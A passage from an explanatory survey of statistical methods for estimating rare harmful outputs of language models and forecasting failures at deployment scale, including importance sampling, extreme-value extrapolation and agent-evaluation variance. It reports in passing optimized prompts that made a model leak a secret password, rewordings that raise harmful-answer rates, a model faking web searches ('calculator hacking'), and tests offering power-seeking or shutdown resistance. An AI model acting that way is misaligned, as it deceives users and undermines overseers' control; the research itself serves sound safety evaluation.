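The reported saving of "10 to 20 times" is the ratio of the sample sizes the researchers chose to compare, which were 10,000 plain samples for the reference and 500 or 1,000 importance samples. At a rate of 0.0001, the reference itself has a relative error of about 100%, so the comparison couldn't have shown a larger saving on the rarest behaviours. The possible saving is smaller on requests with higher rates. At a rate of 10%, a sampling model that gives harmful answers half of the time reduces the number of samples needed by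 at most a factor of nine.

### How the sampling model was built and tested

Angell and colleagues made their sampling models by activation steering, which shifts a network's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes) while it generates text. They found the direction of the shift by comparing average activations on contrasting sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Increasing the strength of the shift makes harmful answers more common but less like the ones the original model would give, so the importance weights become less even.

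Two further settings keep the sampling model close to the original. One blends the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models. The other samples the first part of an answer from the steered model and the rest from the original. The later tokens then have the same probability under the sampling model as under the original, so only the early tokens affect the weight.

To choose the settings, the researchers generated trial answers to 10% of the requests under many random combinations of settings. They picked the combination that gave the highest probability to the harmful trial answers, weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This brings the sampling model as close to the ideal one as the available settings allow, and scoring a combination needs no new samples. They used one combination per tested model for all requests, and for all five models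 it gave a lower error than the other steering strengths they tried.

On StrongREJECT, the estimates from 1,000 importance samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain ones. However, the comparison left out every request whose plain samples contained no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, this excluded 82% of the requests, including all those with the lowest rates.

The method also worked for less dangerous behaviours. Angell and colleagues gave two of the models 20 leading questions meant to draw out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 meant to draw out invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer.

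A separate experiment gives a better check on some of the estimates. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the rate for every version. On Phi-4, the estimated rate was about one in a million for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for one rewording of it. For 100 requests, they then ran 100 plain samples on each original and 100 on its rewording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4.

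Because these were new samples, the increase can't come from picking the luckiest of 25 noisy estimates. It is good evidence that the method can find dangerous wordings. The lowest estimates have no such support from new samples. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's rate of harmful answers at 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would need about 200 billion runs to produce one harmful answer on average.

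The method's steering requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most outside tests of closed models. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of an answer. They tested single answers from small models that don't reason before answering. Their formulas extend to reasoning and to conversations in which a simulated user supplies the other turns, but these involve many more tokens, which would probably make the weights on the samples less even. Any mistakes the judge makes also carry over into the estimate.

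### Scoring one exact text

Importance sampling requires computing the probability of a given text. An evaluator can also do this calculation without importance sampling, for a text that would count as the behaviour. Programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because 400 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which standard floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero.

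If a 20-token sentence has an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, its total is −30 and its probability is e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. Calculating the probability this way involves no sampling error, and no feasible amount of plain sampling could measure a probability this small.

The behaviour itself may be far more common than the sentence. If the behaviour had a million equally likely wordings, its rate would be 10⁻⁷. The score can also mislead an evaluator who compares two models. Suppose the test sentence begins with "Sure" and a new version of the model tends to begin with "Certainly" instead. The test sentence's probability would fall even if the new version gave harmful answers just as often.

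Jones and colleagues used computed probabilities to make forecasts about unseen prompts. Angell and colleagues propose instead using importance-sampling estimates, which cover every wording the judge recognizes.

### Rare answers to random inputs

Rare outputs can also come from rare prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set the temperature to 0, drew random inputs, and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token. At that temperature, this rate is the share of inputs that trigger the token. They cared about rare triggers because an attacker or a change in how people use the model could make them common.

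The experiments used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words. For each kind, the researchers ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could make about 65,000 model calls per estimate. With that many calls, plain sampling would usually miss the target token entirely.

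Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One treated each position separately, sampling tokens more often if they favored the rare output. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it could also find combinations of tokens that favored that output.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which can work without finding any input that triggers the target token. The simpler one measured how far the token's score fell below the highest score and fitted a normal distribution to the gap. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), recorded the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs and split each input's activations into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, making about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the target token. To estimate a probability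 p, plain sampling needs about 1/p samples, while QLD needs about 1/√p in the best case. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. But QLD's estimate is correct only if the two parts are statistically independent.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of p to e, so errors on the rarest tokens count as much as errors on the others. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input:

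| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but not very well. An estimate gets a loss of 1.5 if it is nearly four times too low or about eleven times too high. QLD improved when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, but it levelled off while still less accurate than importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

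They remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when triggers are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if the output is treated as random.

The experiments differ greatly from the situations in which evaluators worry about harmful answers. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and the behaviour was a single output token, which a developer could easily filter out. Wu and Hilton acknowledge both limits.

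### Walking towards the tail

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, return to whole answers on a fixed prompt, using a method from statistical physics. They start with an ordinary answer and change it step by step until it becomes unusual, instead of building a sampling model.

The method needs a graded score φ(y) for each answer. At each step, the program cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It keeps the new version with probability

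min(1, exp(−λ × (φ(new) − φ(old))))

and otherwise goes back to the old one. The number λ sets the direction and strength of the bias. With λ = −1, the program always accepts a new ending that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it by 2 points about 14% of the time. After enough steps, the answers follow the model's own distribution multiplied by exp(−λφ(y)) and rescaled, which favours extreme scores. Such a sequence, in which each step depends only on the current answer, is a Markov chain.

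Dorman and colleagues increased the bias in ten stages in each direction. They then combined the answers from all the stages with some ordinary samples and reweighted them to recover the original distribution, which is again importance sampling. Because the model itself writes every new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the calculation. The evaluator therefore needs only the model's text and an interface that lets the model continue a partly written answer.

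One test of the Markov chain method used TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and prompted it with the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. One score was the automated readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences, so its upper tail shows how often a model trained on simple stories writes something very hard to read. Each method generated more than 400 million tokens. Plain sampling found few or no examples in the tails, while the Markov chain estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could.

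The extreme texts were repetitive rather than sophisticated. In one, the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the index counts as a very long and therefore difficult word. The model also gave many of these texts a fairly high probability. An evaluator who looked only at the estimated rate would have misunderstood what the model was doing.

The lowest estimates have no independent check, because plain sampling never reached probabilities that low. Dorman and colleagues compared the results with those from half as many steps. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their full value, so the researchers consider these estimates reliable only to the right order of magnitude. Some strongly biased chains also got stuck on one extreme answer, because almost any new ending would lower its score.

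The method also works poorly with yes-or-no verdicts, which is a bigger obstacle for safety tests. If every answer near the current one scores 0, the chain can't use the scores to move toward a harmful answer. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded substitute, such as a count of words associated with unsafe text, but the method then depends on how well the substitute tracks real harm.

### Deciding which estimate is better

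Comparing these methods requires scoring their estimates against the true probabilities, and the usual losses work poorly when an estimate is exactly zero. The Itakura–Saito loss divides by the estimate, so a zero makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted curve, which replaced the zeros with a small positive number. But fitting the curve required the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice.

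The adjustment matters because importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark without the adjustment and treated QLD, not importance sampling, as the strongest earlier method.

They propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

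∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

multiplied by p^(α − 2) so that common and rare events count about equally. The small number ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the relative cost of guessing too low and too high. Ignoring ε, these are the losses for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten:

| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 |

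The loss is also proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the expected value of the rate. The squared error of the logarithm, another common choice, isn't proper. A forecaster who thinks a rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷ minimizes that error by reporting 10⁻⁶, although the expected rate is about five times higher.

Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step the estimator keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies. Like QLD, it works on activations, so it can reach some that no real text would produce.

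Which method scored better depended on α. When the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, the new estimator beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD won, because it tends to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates much more. The ranking also reversed under the older losses, so the new loss didn't cause the reversal. An evaluator should therefore decide how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm before comparing the methods' scores.

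The choice of ε is also a judgement. With α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero for a true probability of 10⁻⁷ has a loss of about 330, over a hundred times the loss for a tenfold error. An ε a hundred times smaller would make that loss about ten times larger. They report that varying ε over four orders of magnitude did not change how the methods ranked.

A loss function cannot correct for errors in the reference probabilities used to score the estimates. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² runs, so a reference probability computed from those runs has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that this noise was small compared with the estimators' errors, though it affected the scores for the rarest tokens.

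### What each method can be used for

The methods estimate different quantities, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Rate of a judged behaviour on one prompt | Weights | 10,000 plain samples per prompt, five small models |
| Scoring a fixed text | Probability of one exact wording | Token probabilities | Exact for the wording, unknown for the behaviour |
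| Importance sampling on inputs, or QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Share of random inputs that trigger one token | Weights | 4.3 billion plain samples, models with up to four layers |
| Markov chain (Dorman and colleagues) | Distribution of a graded score on one prompt | Text continued from a chosen point | 4.2 million plain samples, then only internal checks |
| Chain of conditional steps (Parulekar and Liu) | Share of random inputs that trigger one token | Weights | Same benchmark as Wu and Hilton |

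A developer who wants to know how often its model gives harmful answers to a particular request should start with importance sampling, the only method here that researchers have tested on full answers judged for harm. Repeating the estimate with a second sampling model, built differently, would be sensible because it may produce a style of harmful answer that the first misses.

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read the replies can't use any of these methods, except perhaps the Markov chain if the interface accepts partly written answers. Otherwise the evaluator must use plain sampling, which by the rule of three takes about 30,000 runs per prompt without an occurrence to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

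## Forecasting failures across a large deployment

A deployed model may answer millions or billions of prompts, far more than anyone can run 30,000 times each. Before release, a developer has to use a much smaller set of test prompts to predict what will happen on n real ones. Jones and colleagues use three measures of the risk of failure. The table applies them to 10,000 prompts, of which 9,900 each fail once in a million runs and 100 each fail once in a thousand.

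| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest per-prompt rate | max p(xᵢ) | 0.1% |
| Share of prompts above a threshold τ | share with p(xᵢ) > τ | 1% for τ = 0.01% |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one run per prompt | 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)) | 10.4% |

The 9,900 safer prompts contribute 0.0099 expected failures and the 100 riskier ones contribute 0.1. So 1% of the prompts account for about 91% of the expected failures, and fixing the model's behavior on those prompts alone would cut the chance of at least one failure from about 10% to 1%. With a million prompts in the same proportions, the expected number of failures is 11, and the chance of none is about 1 in 60,000. The highest failure rate for any single prompt is still only 1 in 1,000, so that rate can seem reassuring even when the third measure is not.

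If the n prompts are random draws from the prompt distribution, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, where μ is the average failure rate, so an accurate estimate of μ would be enough to forecast the third measure. But most of the average comes from prompts that a small test may not include. A test of 100 prompts from the example has a 37% chance of containing none of the riskier kind. In that case, the developer would forecast a 1% chance of failure over the 10,000 prompts, even if they knew the exact failure rate on every test prompt.

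### Extending the tail

Jones and colleagues try to forecast the rates of prompts riskier than any in the test. The evaluator first estimates the per-prompt rate p on each test prompt and converts it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

All logarithms here are natural. A rate of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has −1.93, and 50% has 0.37. Any real number is a valid score and converts back to a rate between 0 and 1, so the extrapolation can't produce a rate above 100%.

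The evaluator then takes the ten highest scores and estimates the survival probability S(ψ) at each, meaning the share of all prompts that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 prompts this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. A least-squares fit through the ten points gives a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

About one prompt in n should score above ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a, the point where S = 1/n. Converting ψₙ back to a rate with p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)) gives the forecast of the highest rate among n prompts.

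Suppose the line passes through a rate of one in a million for the top 1% of prompts and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. It then predicts the last three rows of this table:

| One prompt in | Score | Rate it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the score by the same amount, which here multiplies −log p by two thirds. The other two measures also use the same line. The evaluator finds the share of prompts above a threshold by reading S off the line at that threshold. To estimate the chance of at least one failure, a program draws n rates at random, taking ordinary ones from the test results and extreme ones from the line, and puts them into the formula.

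The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families. For one of these, the Gumbel, log S is close to linear in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues give a looser argument, by analogy with training, for expecting the Gumbel rather than the other two. When developers train language models, the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching through more prompts for a bad output is a bit like training more towards that output, so the highest score might grow in the same way. Because this is only an analogy, the main evidence for the Gumbel has to come from the experiments.

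### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to draw out instructions without mentioning the answer. The researchers split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the line fitted to the ten highest test scores with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

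The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | What counted as the behaviour | Line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate | Probability of one exact sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | Probability of one keyword within that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | Probability of one exact sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
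| Highest rate | Sampled answers that contain the keyword | 0.17 | not available |

The first three rows use computed probabilities of fixed text, and only the last uses text sampled from the model. The first three therefore show that the tail of these probabilities is fairly regular, which is a weaker result than showing that harmful behaviour is fairly regular.

The line forecast the highest rate to within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the test had 900 prompts and the deployment 90,000. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large by comparison. If it covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors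 because they make a model seem safer than it is.

The smaller experiment, with sampled answers, used Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 prompts, with 100 answers per prompt, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced the keyword. The researchers left out substances for which some prompt in a first batch of 100 already worked at least half the time. The error of 0.17 is about a factor of 1.5. It isn't comparable with the 1.7 above, because the highest rates here were often large and a forecast can't overshoot a true rate of 60% by much. Reporting the highest rate in the test as the forecast is a fairer comparison, and it was wrong by a factor of about three. When the highest rate was below 50% in the test but above it in the deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

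To study ordinary use, Jones and colleagues also generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The probability of choosing the bad option is easy to compute. For the highest rate, the line's average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, though the two did about equally well on averages over ten questions. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what the model does with real tools.

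They also tested the forecasts on deciding whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling method to estimate risk for 309 harmful requests and 25 harmless rewordings of each. For the request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, whose rate on Phi-4 rose from one in a million to 19%, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated rate from about one in 8 million to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B and from one in 5,000 to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4 and Qwen had the same riskiest wording, but Llama had a different one, so an evaluator can't use one list of bad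 wordings for every model.

Someone who tested only the original wording on Phi-4 would badly underestimate the risk of the request as users phrase it. Even if the other 24 rewordings were no riskier than the original, the average rate over all 26 versions would be 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original's.

Angell and colleagues then pooled the 7,725 rewordings, picked 30% at random as a test set and treated the other 70% as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a rate of at most τ, the chance that n new prompts include one with a higher rate is

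1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of test prompts have a rate above 10%, for example, a hundred new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. The predictions from the 30% closely matched the results in the other 70%.

This was a much easier test than the one in Jones and colleagues' work. The deployment was only about 2.3 times the size of the test set, and the formula doesn't fit a tail to the test results, so it gives zero probability to any rate above the highest in the test. The random split also put rewordings of the same request on both sides. Each request had 25 rewordings, so its chance of being absent from the test set was only about 1 in 7,500. The experiment therefore shows that a sample of wordings predicts other wordings of the same requests, but it doesn't show that results on 309 requests predict the result on a 310th.

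### Where the extrapolation breaks

Ten points are not many for a line extrapolated a hundred times further than the data. In the example above, if the top 0.1% of prompts had a rate of 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the two points would put the highest rate among 100,000 prompts at about 7% instead of 1.7%. With 1 in 30,000, it would be 0.3%. Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts from many test sets halved the error in the predicted share of prompts above a threshold, but a developer with only one test set can't do that.

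Estimating the rates by sampling can make the highest ones look too high. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. By luck alone, the highest observed rate will usually be 5% or 6%, and the ten prompts with the highest observed rates will seem more prone to failure than the rest. Sampling those ten prompts again and using only the new answers removes this bias. Prompts with no observed failures can't go into the fit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

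*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast tends to be too high, partly because of where the method places its points. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a 1-in-1,001 score, but the true rarity of that score varies from test to test and averages about 1 in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The line therefore makes the rates climb too fast. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high than too low, increasingly so the further they reached.

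The shape of the tail can instead make the forecast too low, which happens if the highest scores grow faster than a straight line. The worst case is a separate cluster of dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to such a cluster, and each prompt in it causes a failure 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts will include none of them nine times out of ten, and its ten highest scores will then come only from ordinary prompts. A deployment of a million prompts would include about 100 from the cluster and produce about ten failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecaster that sees only ordinary prompts can do better.

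They built such a case with a small model told to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% had endings that a search algorithm had optimized to make the model leak it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were therefore too low, as the researchers intended. When they also drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack, the squared error more than quadrupled.

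Their evidence from real prompts is more worrying. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and computed the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast for a deployment of about 2,000 prompts, only eight times the size of the test, was too low by a factor of about 60. So a developer can't count on the upward bias in the results of Jones and colleagues as a safety margin in other settings.

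Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test. On new passwords, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far rarer. A version that changes the model much less cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. They checked for such leaks and found none.

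A tail estimate also applies only to the mix of prompts used to make it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and estimated how often these would trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method needs only the replies, and it worked with as few as 200. The estimates varied substantially with the model used to build the prompts, and the researchers say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

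### Forecasts compared with real traffic

OpenAI has checked forecasts made without extrapolation against deployed models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations users had held with an earlier model, deleted everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real ChatGPT traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models in the GPT-5 series.

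Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. There were 13 such changes among the types of disallowed content that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the usual tests got it right in 7.

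For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its forecasts were closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Developers' private logs made better test prompts than public ones, with forecasts wrong by an average factor of 1.75 using recent ChatGPT traffic and 2.4 using WildChat conversations.

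The methods above work for behaviours common enough to count. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that there were at most ten unknown kinds and that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. On those assumptions, the result rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000 for a single behaviour named in advance that the audit would recognize from one example.

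A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a billion real conversations would contain about 100 such failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Oversampling would still miss a failure that arises only when users do something new with the model, because no old conversation would contain that new use.

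## How many runs an agent on long tasks needs

A developer can simulate a million chat replies because each one is cheap. An agent that fixes software or runs experiments may take dozens or hundreds of steps per run, and every step takes time and costs money. The agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used an average of about 430,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per run. An evaluator can therefore afford fewer runs, even though each run has more points at which chance can change the result.

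### Where the variation comes from

An agent's choice of one word over another can change what it sees next, whereas a chatbot's changes only the text that it will continue. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two runs in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, had to add a method to a piece of the Django web framework. Both used temperature 0 and were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

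Runs usually diverge even earlier than that. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained further for coding, the median first difference came at token 5 with temperature 1.0 and at token 56 with temperature 0.

The environment also adds randomness. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) lists timeouts, slow pages and server errors as sources of variation for web agents. Benchmark designers can remove much of this variation. *ContractBench* (2026) uses a simulated clock, fixed random seeds and temperature 0, and most of its repeated runs were identical. Eight of its 33 tasks accounted for most of the remaining variation, particularly those in which the agent had to decide when to act.

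*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents short office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and found that repeated runs could call the same tools in the same order but pass them different values. An evaluator who compared only the names of the tools would miss the difference.

A model acting as judge can also score the same run differently on different occasions. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete repeats of a test gave success rates with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for one agent and 0.70 for another. Judging one fixed set of runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for the same two models in a different set-up. Some of the apparent variation between agent runs may therefore come from the judge, though three repeats are too few to estimate how much.

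### How small step rates accumulate

Suppose an agent has a probability q of doing something harmful at each step, such as deleting a file it should have kept. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in L steps is 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ, the same formula as for repeated runs. If q is 0.1%, the chance over 500 steps is 39%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a q of about 1 in 50,000.

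Steps in a run are rarely independent, because they share a prompt, a plan and a history. If an agent misreads an instruction at the start, it may act on the mistake for the rest of the run. The table shows how much this matters when the average rate stays at 0.1% per step, or 0.5 events per 500-step run:

| How the events occur | Runs with at least one event |
|---|---|
| Independently at every step | 39% |
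| At a rate of 1% per step in one run in ten, never in the rest | 10% |
| At every step in one run in 1,000, never in the rest | 0.1% |
| Exactly once in half of the runs, never in the rest | 50% |

The last two rows are the extremes. A shared cause usually concentrates the events in fewer runs, so the calculation that assumes independence tends to overstate how many runs contain an event and understate how many events an affected run contains. In the second row, an affected run contains five events on average.

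Dependence between steps also limits what runs without an event can show. If ten runs of 500 steps each contain no event, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an event in a 500-step run is 26%, as for any ten trials without an event, whether or not the steps are independent. Bounds for runs of other lengths do depend on whether the steps are independent. If they are, the bound is 3% for a 50-step run and 95% for a 5,000-step run. If a misreading at the start determines whether an event occurs, and any event appears within the first 50 steps, the bound is 26% for all three lengths.

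### Ten runs on each of 500 coding tasks

The largest of these studies of variation is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automated tests mark as solved or unsolved. It tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. The researchers ran each model in two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and decide what it sees) and at two temperatures in each, which made 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

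Most published scores come from a single pass through the tasks. Over ten passes with the same configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is the better measure because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of passes.

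With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes by the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time, and many claimed improvements are no larger than these differences.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the measured standard deviation, which was at least as high as at the normal temperature for all six combinations of model and scaffold. Ten passes are too few to show that it actually rose. Some agents also performed worse at temperature 0. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0.

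The number of passes each agent needs in a comparison is roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation / gap)²

for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This is the earlier formula for comparing two policies, with 2 × 2.8² rounded up to 16. The study gives these numbers of passes per agent:

| Gap to detect | SD 0.7 points | SD 1.5 points | SD 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
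| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At about 430,000 tokens per run, 36 passes through 500 tasks would use nearly 8 billion tokens for each agent. The smallest numbers in the table are optimistic because they hold only if the evaluator already knows the standard deviation, which one or two passes can't reveal.

These calculations also treat the 500 tasks as the whole population. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in the other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks outside the benchmark, the formula for dividing a budget between prompts and repeats gives a standard error of about 2.1 points after one pass. Unlimited passes would lower it only to about 1.5 points.

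An agent's total score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. In five attempts, this agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, which leaves 37% that it solved only some of the time. On the LeetCode problems described earlier, where models wrote programs without acting as agents, that share was about 20%. The models and temperatures differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

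*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same instability in a benchmark of planning problems such as routing and staff scheduling, with up to 45 minutes of agent time per task. One agent, run three times under identical settings, solved 11 of the 34 hardest tasks at least once but only one of them every time. Thirteen of the 14 agents in the main comparison were run only once, and the top two solved 38 and 37 of the 107 tasks, a difference that gives almost no evidence about which is better.

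### Fifty-two runs of one task

A company choosing an agent for its own work may care more about one task than about an average over 500. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) tested agents on one such task. The agents received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers scored the result on a million flights the agents never saw, using the AUC (also called the AUROC), which is the chance that the program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

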